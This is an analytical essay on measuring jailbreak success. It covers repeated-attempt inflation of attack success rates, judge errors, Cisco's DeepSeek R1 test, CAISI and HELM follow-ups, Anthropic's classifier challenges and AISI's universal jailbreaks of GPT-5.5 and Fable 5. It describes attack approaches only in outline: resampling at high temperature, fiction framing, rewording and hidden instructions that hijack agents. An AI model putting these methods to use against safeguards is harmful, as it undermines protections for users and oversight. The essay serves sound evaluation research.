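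In most jailbreak studies, "attack success rate" means the share of requests on which the attacker eventually gets an answer. A researcher can raise it by trying each request more times, without improving the attack. This is easy to miss because the term sounds like the share of attempts that work.

### What 392 attempts do to a small chance

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request with probability p each time, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

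chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 1 per cent and K is 392, the chance of at least one success is about 98 per cent. Even if p is 0.1 per cent, the chance is about a third.

The formula applies to one request at a time, and an average over many requests can hide how the success rate varies between them. For example, one model might always answer 20 out of 100 harmful requests and never answer the other 80, while another answers each of the 100 with a probability of 20 per cent on each attempt. A test with one attempt per request gives about 20 per cent for both. With 49 attempts per request, the first model still scores 20 per cent, but the second scores nearly 100.

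Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they repeated the experiment with 100 of Huang's requests. They drew 49 answers per request from each combination of settings to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repeated attempts. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures (temperature is the main control on randomness). Raising the temperature made success less likely on many requests, but it raised the chance on others from almost zero to a small one, and dozens of attempts turned many of those small chances into successes. The varied settings had helped mostly because Huang's team also made so many attempts. Judged on single answers, the rival's 31 per cent might even be the better score, although the two figures come from different teams' runs.

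Neither a larger sample nor a significance test would have exposed the problem, because a gap between 89 and 31 per cent on a hundred requests is far too wide to be chance. For a fairer test, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest trying 392 of the 500 prompts that the rival method produced along the way and counting a success if any of them works.

### Asking again without a jailbreak

If a jailbreak succeeds largely because it is tried many times, its baseline should also be tried repeatedly. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, allowing each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request but the baseline only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests, unmodified, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, one of the safest in that evaluation. They sent each request 50 times at a very high temperature of 2.0. At least one answer counted as a success for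 83 per cent of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88 per cent on that model, plus or minus four points, and most of the others had scored below 60.

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that the 83 and the 88 are not directly comparable, because they used a different judge from Chu's team. They expect the two judges to agree on most answers, but that may be optimistic. Their judge was a classifier released by Huang's team. Nguyen and colleagues used the classifier from the same study in a similar test, sending 50 unmodified AdvBench requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 100 times each, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. The table compares the results with those for one answer per request.

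| Answers per request | Keyword matching | Huang's classifier | Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The 100 per cent means only that every request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase, and some of those answers were incoherent. A member of the team read the answers and judged, by an admittedly subjective standard, that about 42 per cent of the requests had produced a real success. The classifier's figure was nearly double that. If it overcounted as much on the answers that Chouldechova and colleagues collected, at a temperature more likely to produce garbled text, the true figure is well below 83 per cent, and repetition alone may not match the best jailbreak. But a rise from nothing to 42 per cent is large, and a researcher who used a baseline of one attempt would credit all of it to the jailbreak being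 tested.

The same result also weakens reassuring claims from developers. A model refused all 50 requests when each was tried once, but complied with about 20 of them when they were tried repeatedly. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that tests with a single attempt misclassify 7.6 per cent of prompts. A company that reports how often its model refuses should therefore also report how many times it tried each request.

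A judge's mistakes accumulate over attempts by the same formula. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly accepts 1 per cent of failed answers. If its errors are independent, a useless attack will appear to succeed on 39.5 per cent of requests after 50 attempts at each, and on 98 per cent after 392. Real errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would make the inflation smaller. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the most attempts had the highest success rate before a crude correction for false positives and the lowest after it. The correction multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that people had confirmed. This lowers the rate too much for an attack that collected several flagged answers to one request, because only one of them has to be genuine.

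### Comparable quantities and valid measurements

Chouldechova and colleagues' first condition, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the quantities be worth comparing. To check it, a researcher has to write down what each rate estimates: what counts as success, which population of requests the test list represents, what the attacker is allowed to do, and how the results of several attempts combine into one verdict per request. Comparing the best of 392 answers with a single answer fails on the last point.

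Inconsistent terminology can hide the same problem. Some researchers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which any variant of an attack worked, while others use it for the score of the best single variant across all requests. On the same data, the first figure can never be lower than the second and is often much higher. Comparisons between topics are doubtful too. If a model answers more requests about adult content than about hate speech, its safeguards may be weaker on adult content, or those requests may have been milder. Chouldechova and colleagues found no principled method in current practice for making lists of requests on different topics equally hard.

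Their second condition, measurement validity, applies to the test requests as well as to the judge. Many of Chu's requests fail it because answering them wouldn't break any policy. The "harmful" requests about adult content included one for tips on using adult dating apps and one about how adult websites charge their subscribers. In some categories, 80 to 94 per cent of the requests succeeded without any jailbreak.

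Only one of the political requests clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Most also began with "Can you" or "Could you", so they could be read as asking whether the model was able to do something forbidden. Llama 3 answered some of them by asking for more details. Chu and colleagues nevertheless reported that jailbreaks succeeded most often in this category, more than 80 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading, and their reading of the ten requests supports that judgement.

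Invalid requests distort scores more when an attack gets repeated attempts, because a model will sooner or later answer a question that it has no reason to refuse. Such questions raise every attack's score and make good and bad attacks look alike. They don't explain why repetition came so close to the best jailbreak, since both faced the same 160 requests. But because some of those requests were invalid, neither 83 nor 88 per cent is the share of dangerous requests that the model answered.

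### How the number of attempts changes a ranking

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the ranking of attacks depends on the number of attempts allowed. On the small model Vicuna, an attack that wraps the request in fiction scored 32 per cent with one answer per request. An attack that repeatedly rewords the request scored 64 per cent with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When the team allowed each attack five answers per request, the ranking reversed, with the fiction attack rising to 66 per cent and the rewording attack falling to 16 per cent.

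This result can't be attributed to the number of attempts alone, because cutting the rewording attack from five searches to one also left it with fewer starting points. Nguyen and colleagues say that their test can't separate the two effects. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide cleaner evidence in *Fair ASR*, where they changed only the number of attempts. One attack beat another by 60.5 to 43.5 per cent at five attempts per request but lost by 91.5 to 96.0 per cent at 100, so which of the two is stronger depends on the number of attempts.

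### One experiment, 108 possible results

Jailbreak researchers choose more than the number of attempts. Suppose a team can choose from three judges, three limits on attempts, four lists of requests, and three score thresholds for counting an answer as a success. These choices produce 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 108 success rates, and the team could defend putting almost any of them in its abstract. Simmons and colleagues found that four such choices were enough to produce false positives most of the time. Their calculation doesn't carry over directly, because a jailbreak study usually estimates a rate instead of testing whether an effect exists. But a reader who sees only the highest of the 108 rates can't tell whether the others were close to it or close to zero.

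In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) measured how much one attack's success rate varied with its settings. They ran it on the small model Mistral-7B with 36 combinations of two settings, using the same judge and the same 100 requests each time. The best combination succeeded on 81 per cent of requests, the average was about 16 per cent, and several combinations never worked. They say that reporting only the best result would overstate typical performance by a factor of five. This seems a little unfair, because the average depends on which settings they included, and a real attacker would soon abandon the useless ones. Reporting the best combination is reasonable if the researcher chooses it using one set of requests and measures its success rate on a separate set.

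Maple and colleagues also found that each of the 100 requests succeeded with at least one of the 36 combinations, and argue that 81 per cent therefore understates the danger. They may be right, but the 100 per cent figure also reflects the best of many attempts. To interpret it, a reader would need to know how often the unmodified requests succeed when they also get 36 attempts.

Researchers make other choices without noticing them. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues ran a single attack on Llama 3.1 8B in several ways that a careful researcher might have chosen. The versions differed in how the conversation was laid out, how precisely the computer stored the model's numbers, and which characters the attack could use. The success rate ranged from 71 to 85 per cent. When the team left out the system message, the standing instructions that come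 before a conversation, the rate fell to 47 per cent. Researchers often don't report these details, so a new attack could appear to beat an old one by 14 points only because two teams had set up the same model differently.

Beyer and colleagues also found studies that used as few as 40 requests from a longer list, and many studies gave little or no explanation of how they had chosen theirs. Without an explanation, readers can't rule out that researchers chose requests that favoured their results. Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. Even with 75 successes in 150 requests, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 42 to 58 per cent. Beyer and colleagues concede that small tests are cheap and fast, and that they can be enough to show that an attack works when its effect is large.

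Peer review has not removed these problems. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) checked 72 papers on language models and security, published at leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, for nine common pitfalls. They found at least one in every paper, and the papers discussed only 15.7 per cent of the pitfalls present. One of the five most common was not identifying the exact version of the model. The result is less damning than it sounds, because many of the papers had nothing to do with jailbreaks and the researchers also counted pitfalls they judged only likely to be present.

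Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, re-ran 30 published attacks under conditions matched to the original papers. Their results differed from the published success rates by 5.7 points on average, with some higher and some lower, although they retried only the results that came out much too low. Most of the published rates therefore seem accurate for the conditions they were measured under, but comparing two of them is misleading when those conditions differ.

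### When repeated attempts are a fair test

Huang's team could reasonably reply that real attackers also try again after a refusal. Anyone who has downloaded a model can change its settings and query it as often as they like, so testing such a model with one attempt per request would understate the risk. Repeated attempts are a fair threat model as long as the researcher states how many there were and allows the same number for the baseline and any rival attack. A graph of success against the number of attempts is better still, because readers can look up the number that fits their own case.

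That number is probably smaller for a commercial service. Companies limit how fast a customer can send requests, and Beyer and colleagues point out that a stream of nearly identical requests looks suspicious and is easy to filter. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left commercial models out of its tests partly because sending harmful requests had often led to suspended accounts. An attacker could realistically make 392 attempts per request against Llama 2, but would probably get fewer against a closely monitored product.

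An attacker also has to recognise the answer that worked. Huang's team did this with a scoring model they had trained in the same way as the judge. Someone who wants code for breaking into a computer can run each version to see whether it works, so the best of 392 answers may be a fair measure of the danger. A novice who wants instructions for a weapon can't safely test 392 answers, and probably can't tell by reading them which one is correct. For that person, the success rate of a single answer is closer to the real risk.

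## DeepSeek R1 and the 50-prompt test

A success rate also depends on how many requests the researchers try, and readers can't tell from a rate of 100 per cent how few there were. On January 31, 2025, Cisco, an American networking and security company, published a blog post about DeepSeek R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It was in the news because it seemed to match OpenAI's best models at a fraction of the cost. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried to jailbreak it on 50 harmful requests and succeeded on all 50.

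The post also said that this result "contrasts starkly with other leading models" and suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It therefore made claims about a rate, a comparison and a cause, which the 50 requests support to very different degrees.

### How Cisco ran the test

The requests came from HarmBench, a public list that jailbreak researchers often use. According to *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025), HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and its makers left out requests that might be innocent in some contexts. It should therefore mostly avoid the problem with Chu's list, where many of the "harmful" requests broke no policy. Cisco's team drew 50 requests at random and ran an automated attack on each, with R1 at its least random setting. Software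 checked the replies for refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks.

*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the same team dated four days later, gives more detail. The team named the attack Adversarial Reasoning and reported the same rates as in the post for every model but one, so the two almost certainly describe the same experiment. The team used HarmBench's own classifier as the judge, with instructions to reject vague replies, and read every reply that it passed. This was stricter than the judging in the Scots Gaelic study, but the instructions accept code that contains errors, so a "success" might not have worked for a criminal. The attack could also try up to 240 prompts per request, and the request counted as a success if one of them worked.

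Cisco had a commercial interest in the result. The researchers came from Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before. Cisco sells AI Defense, which tests models by a similar automated method, and the post advises businesses to use "third-party guardrails". This interest is a better reason to be wary of how the post framed the comparison with other models than to doubt the count of 50, since the team used a public list of prompts and described its judge.

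### What 50 requests can show

The post gave results for six models. The table adds the paper's revised figure for OpenAI's o1-preview and the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for each count.

| Model | Successes out of 50 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% | 92.9–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 48 | 96% | 86.3–99.5% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 43 | 86% | 73.3–94.2% |
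| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 32 | 64% | 49.2–77.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 18 | 36% | 22.9–50.8% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI), post | 13 | 26% | 14.6–40.3% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI), paper | 28 | 56% | 41.3–70.0% |

R1's interval is the easiest to derive. If the attack really worked on a share p of all such requests, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be p^50. Statisticians building a 95 per cent interval allow a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end, so the lower limit is the value of p for which

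p^50 = 0.025

which gives p = 0.929. In other words, R1 might have refused about 7 per cent of HarmBench's requests, and a sample of 50 could still have missed every one of them.

R1 and Llama differ by two refusals. If the two models were equally weak and the refusals fell at random among the 100 results, both refusals would fall on the same model about half the time. The test therefore gives no good reason to think R1 is weaker than Llama. The gap between R1 and GPT-4o, which refused seven times, is less likely to be due to chance. Although their intervals overlap slightly, the chance that all seven refusals would fall on one model is about 1 in 80. Chance is not a serious explanation for the gap between R1 and either o1-preview or Claude.

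The team would have needed roughly 150 requests per model to separate 100 from 96 per cent. At the same rate, Llama would then have refused six, and if the two models were equally weak, all six refusals would fall on one of them only about 3 per cent of the time. Cisco said its whole assessment cost less than $50, so a larger sample looks affordable, although people would have had to check more replies. In a 2026 study of 15 closed models, Cisco used 2,006 single-message prompts per model. At a success rate of 50 per cent, that sample gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, compared with about 14 for a sample of 50.

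A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in the sample. The o1-preview figure rose from 26 per cent in the post to 56 per cent in the paper, too large a change to be due to chance. The attack's settings probably explain it. Sabbaghi and colleagues reported four versions of the attack that allowed many attempts, with success rates ranging from 6 to 56 per cent on o1-preview and from 78 to 94 per cent on GPT-4o. R1 was tested against only one of the four, which had an 86 per cent success rate on GPT-4o. If that rate had been 94 per cent, or 47 out of 50, GPT-4o would also have been statistically indistinguishable from R1.

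### Why similar requests count for less

The intervals in the table count each request as a separate piece of evidence. That is reasonable for a claim about HarmBench, because the team sampled from the list at random. But the intervals are too narrow for a claim about harmful requests in general, because the 50 requests came from only six categories, such as cybercrime and misinformation. A model that complies with one request for hacking code will probably comply with the next, so the second result adds less evidence than the first.

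Claude's results varied widely by category. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* reported that the attack succeeded on 87.5 per cent of the cybercrime requests put to Claude, but on only about 26 per cent in the other categories. The first figure fits seven successes out of eight, and the second fits 11 out of the remaining 42. If the sample had contained twice as many cybercrime requests, Claude would have looked much weaker. Eight requests are also too few to estimate the cybercrime success rate precisely, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for seven out of eight runs from 47 to almost 100 per cent.

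Survey statisticians adjust for this kind of clustering with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of requests, m is the average number per category, and ρ measures how alike the results within a category are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different categories) to 1 (identical). With 50 requests in six categories, m is about 8.3. If, for illustration, ρ were 0.2, the 50 requests would carry as much information as about 20 independent ones, and the lower limit for R1 would fall from 93 to about 83 per cent. Adding more requests from the same six categories would help less and less, so a researcher who wants to generalise should also add new kinds of request.

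### What the headlines left out

Most of the coverage presented R1 as an outlier. Dyos (2025), in Fortune's *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, compared R1 only with o1-preview, which had an attack success rate of 26 per cent. Tangermann, in *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, and Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an F in Safety From Researchers* both mentioned Llama's 96 per cent, but under headlines about DeepSeek alone. Llama would also have got an F by the same standard. Techzine's *DeepSeek is unsafe and it's got nothing to do with China* said that only Llama came close and praised the "robust" guardrails of OpenAI's chatbots, without mentioning that the attack had worked on GPT-4o 86 per cent of the time. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* attributed the 86 per cent to "GPT 1.5 Pro",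 which doesn't exist.

Cisco deserves much of the blame. In the text of its post, it named only o1 for comparison and left the other models' results to a chart and a table. It also said the other leading models had shown "at least partial resistance", a generous description of Llama's two refusals in 50. One reader commented under the post that "the graphic clearly shows that Llama and GPT 4o don't fare much better". Anyone who had looked at the chart could have written a more accurate headline, for example that the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against three of the six models.

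The suggestion about DeepSeek's training has the least support. ITPro pointed out that there was no direct evidence for it, and the results for the other models count against it. Llama 3.1, which is not one of the new reasoning models, did almost as badly, while o1-preview, which is one, did much better. Sabbaghi and colleagues also attacked a Llama 3 variant that had a strict safety filter and succeeded on only 2 per cent of requests. DeepSeek may instead have spent less on safety, which is how Hartford explains a later result in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Testing whether the training method itself weakens safety would require comparing versions of one model trained in different ways.

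### Later tests of DeepSeek's models

The best-known follow-up came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on September 30, 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, an updated R1, responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than the leading American models.

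A gap of 94 to 8 is too wide for small samples or an imperfect judge to explain, and it confirms what Cisco found about the best-defended models. But CAISI had its own reasons to draw attention to the gap. President Trump's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Hartford, a critic of the evaluation, accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-trained American ones, but objects that CAISI left out older American models. The missing models include Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, the two that had scored closest to R1 in Cisco's test, so CAISI's results can't show whether R1 was unusually weak for its time.

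Tests with a wider range of models suggest that it wasn't. HELM Safety, a set of tests run by Stanford University, gives models HarmBench requests with no attack and scores them from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest. In figures collected in November 2025 for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), R1 scored 0.47 and Grok-4, from the American company xAI, scored 0.40. GPT-5 scored 0.98. These figures also provide a baseline, which Cisco's post lacked. If R1 answered roughly half of such requests without an attack, the attack accounts for only about half of the 100 per cent.

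Cisco's later work supports this. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in Cisco's tests of eight models with downloadable weights, the highest success rate was 92.78 per cent, in long conversations with Mistral Large-2, a French company's model. In the 2026 study of closed models, attacks in long conversations succeeded 88.3 per cent of the time against a version of Grok 4.1 Fast, 73.4 per cent against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 24.7 per cent against GPT-5.4. The variation among American companies is nearly as wide as the gap Cisco reported between R1 and o1-preview.

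In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, for the research group FAR.AI in May 2026, using DeepSeek's own service. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, while R1 had fallen far short of that in Stanford's test. But each of their three attacks succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time in every subject, and one was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, used unchanged. DeepSeek seems to have improved its refusals of plain requests without making the model much harder to attack. Struppek and colleagues tested no other company's model, so their result doesn't show how DeepSeek compares with its competitors.

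The weakness is not common to all Chinese models, though some readers of the 2025 evaluation assumed it was. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most malicious hacking requests even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI judged it potentially more robust than the other Chinese models it tested, including DeepSeek V4. The hacking test had only 30 requests, so even if a model refused all of them, the true jailbreak success rate could be as high as 12 per cent.

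That assessment also shows why the gap between DeepSeek and the best American models is hard to interpret. CAISI tested the American models with their classifiers running, as the public uses them, and the Chinese ones without added protection, as they would run on a user's own computer. This is a reasonable way to compare what an attacker would face, but a poor way to compare how well each company trained its model to refuse. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also remove its refusals altogether, so CAISI treats its jailbreak results for such models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them. Llama 3.1's score against R1 should be read the same way, because its weights can also be downloaded.

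## Anthropic's public challenge and the claim that no universal jailbreak was found

On February 3, 2025, three days after Cisco's post about DeepSeek, Anthropic invited the public to find a universal jailbreak for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had protected the model with new classifiers trained on artificial examples of allowed and forbidden content. The challenge had eight levels. Each level was a question about chemical weapons that the system was supposed to refuse, and a participant passed it by getting a detailed answer.

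Anthropic had already run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype, for a reward of up to $15,000. They needed a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed by that goal because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap. His objection is fair, because "no universal jailbreak" would be true whether the best participant got no answers or nine, and Anthropic's post doesn't indicate which was closer to the truth.

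### Four winners and one universal jailbreak

The public challenge lasted a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did in the last two.

Four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic judged that only one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It considered a second borderline because the finder had to rework the method for several questions and give the model parts of the answer to the last one. The other two used methods that didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. A headline could therefore have accurately said that the public broke the system once, twice or four times, depending on what counted as a break.

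An organiser therefore has to define success before a contest begins. Anthropic had an interest in the lowest of those numbers and the participants in the highest, so choosing a definition after the entries came in would have been a researcher degree of freedom that affected the prize money. Anthropic largely avoided this problem. Two days into the challenge, before anyone had passed, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It later added prizes for the other two winners and paid out $55,000 in all. The borderline case shows that even with a written definition, someone still had to judge how much reworking turns one jailbreak into several.

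The definition also affects how people remember the result. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the successor system, mentions only that participants found one universal jailbreak. That is correct under the contest's rules, but it omits the three other participants who obtained everything the contest required.

Anthropic's chart of the results shows 339 users passing the first level, the same number that the text gives for all participants. The total therefore seems to leave out people who tried but never passed the first level. If so, 4 out of 339 overstates the share of challengers who succeeded.

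Claude graded each submitted answer by comparing it with one from an internal model that had no safeguards, and passed the answer if the two shared enough details. This is much stricter than checking that the model didn't refuse, but it tests resemblance instead of correctness, so an answer could pass by repeating the other model's mistakes. The grader also refused to mark about 1 per cent of submissions, and 10 per cent of those for the fourth question. Most of the people affected submitted again. Anthropic found that 0.26 per cent of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run, and it regraded the entries of the two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth.

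On February 3, the first day of the challenge, TestingCatalog, a news site about AI products, posted that it had passed all eight levels. Anthropic says that nobody did so until days later, and its report of the results doesn't mention the post. A real jailbreak, an error by the grader, or a fault in the web page that let users advance without a jailbreak would all produce the same screen of completed levels. Only the answers could show which had happened, so an organiser should publish a ruling on every disputed pass.

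### What zero in 198,000 rules out

In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a test of the successor system, unlike the earlier one, had produced no universal jailbreak. Red-teamers, people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, had spent over 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts. They did find one vulnerability that Anthropic rated as high-risk. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper, counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as those of an undefended model.

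Zero successes in 198,000 attempts looks overwhelming, and the method used earlier for DeepSeek's 50 out of 50 turns it into an upper limit. If each attempt had the same chance p of producing a universal jailbreak, and the attempts were independent, the limit is the value of p for which

(1 − p)^198,000 = 0.025

which gives p = 0.0000186, or about 1 in 54,000. Even taken at face value, this is less reassuring than it sounds. At that rate, another 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four universal jailbreaks on average. An attacker needs only one, and can then use it repeatedly until somebody notices.

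However, the attempts were not independent. A red-teamer may make thousands of variations on one idea, so the effective sample is far smaller than the number of attempts, as with Cisco's six categories of request. The number of participants is often a better guide to the effective sample size. In Anthropic's first bounty, none of the 183 participants found a universal jailbreak, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 2 per cent among people like them. In the public challenge, only one of 339 participants found one. If that were the true rate, a group of 183 would include nobody able to find one about 58 per cent of the time. The two tests used different questions and classifier versions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the first bounty's result was weak evidence that no universal jailbreak existed.

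The public challenge shows that many failed attempts don't rule out later success. If participants spread their chats evenly over the week, they had about 214,000 before anyone passed every level, more than all the attempts in the 2026 test. Four people passed every level in the next two days.

The most serious limitation of the calculation is that it assumes future attackers will resemble past ones in skill, tools, patience and knowledge of the system. A criminal group with its own automated search, or an expert who knows how the classifiers work, isn't a random draw from the people who enter bounties. Anthropic's automated test of the 2025 classifiers has a similar limitation. The classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, which is a large improvement but is little evidence of how they would perform against an attack that nobody had written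 yet.

Anthropic argues that its 2025 challenge was in some ways easier for attackers than real misuse would be. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could have investigated suspicious users and updated the system. Both points are reasonable and support the claim that misuse would be difficult, but they don't show that no universal jailbreak exists.

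### The thousand hours before Fable 5's launch

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it said that an outside bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, shows that nearly all of this testing was on a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. That testing was the public part of the bounty, which Anthropic ran with the security firm Gray Swan. Participants made about 100,000 attempts, from which Anthropic inferred "on the order of 1,000 hours" of work. They found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one of the simpler hacking tasks. A private part of the bounty tested Fable 5 itself and received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

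| Test | System attacked | Reported effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype classifiers | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Four passed every level; one universal jailbreak |
| Red-teaming reported in January 2026 | Successor classifiers | Over 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; one high-risk vulnerability |
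| Public bounty, to June 5, 2026 | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | About 1,000 hours, 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two narrow ones |
| Private bounty, 2026 | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |

Anthropic lists the weaknesses of the 2026 bounty. Participants couldn't access the model through code, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after the classifiers blocked it. The private test was short, and its identity checks reduced the number of attempts. One of the defences monitors the model's internal activity and has to be trained separately for each model, so the version on Opus 4.8 was similar to Fable 5's but not identical. The sentence in the launch post omits these caveats, which matter a lot to anyone judging the claim.

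Restrictions like these can affect the results. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could rewind and had up to 400 turns for each task, completed 5 per cent of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57 per cent on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Anthropic doesn't regard the 5 per cent as a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, also did better than the bounty's participants. It found a method that got Opus 4.8, with Fable 5's safeguards, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, after five days adapting an attack on an earlier version, but it didn't find a universal jailbreak. Two other firms, 10a Labs and ALICE, failed to get any of their assigned tasks completed.

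### What the UK institute found

OpenAI reported that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models before and after release, did find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in agentic settings, where the model carries out a task itself over many steps. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration error.

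AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6. OpenAI wrote that AISI often needed only hours to find them, and that they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. With some of them, the model completed long tasks such as finding a software flaw and developing an exploit for it. OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak by launch, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

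OpenAI's internal result for the same model looks much better. The company used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best one it found, the model solved 10 per cent of the tasks in a hacking benchmark while the safeguards were running, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. The zero applies only to a single attack that OpenAI had already studied, so AISI's results are better evidence of what a new attack could do.

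OpenAI gave AISI the exact wording of the policy that the safeguards enforce, the written reasoning of the system that checks answers, and instant feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Ordinary attackers have none of these, so "within hours" probably underestimates how long an equally skilled outsider would need. The jailbreaks are still real, and giving testers this access is a sensible way to find weaknesses before someone with more time does.

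The Fable 5 system card quotes interim findings from AISI. Within a few hours, AISI staff had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task. They could not reliably get it to complete a long one, but they were modifying the attack and thought it might succeed. Anthropic's launch post summarises this fairly, saying that AISI "has made progress towards" a universal jailbreak.

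### How the June 30 statement can be true

Three weeks later, when Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of the model. This doesn't contradict AISI's findings, mainly because of what Anthropic means by the term. The system card calls a hacking jailbreak universal if it unblocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously", and most of the tasks Anthropic used for testing required the model to act, sometimes over a long series of steps. A method that answers single questions in several areas but fails during long tasks doesn't meet that definition. OpenAI told its private red-teamers that, as a first test, an attack was universal if it produced prohibited output on multiple examples. AISI might have met that standard in its first few hours on Fable 5.

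The June 30 statement adds little new evidence, though. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about three days before the suspension. Anthropic said that expert researchers were still testing the model, but did not say whether AISI's modified attack had worked. A reader can accept that Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak and still think a skilled team would probably find one.

Anthropic says in the system card that it expects the classifiers to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This is more useful than the claim that no universal jailbreak was found, because someone can test it, and AISI's interim result is compatible with it. Press accounts tend to miss this distinction. Quartz (2026) relayed Anthropic's statement that the US government, AISI and other organisations had put in thousands of hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak.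 A reader would reasonably suppose that AISI had tried and failed, but AISI had reported substantial progress after a few days and hadn't finished testing.

### Why a successful jailbreak is rarely news

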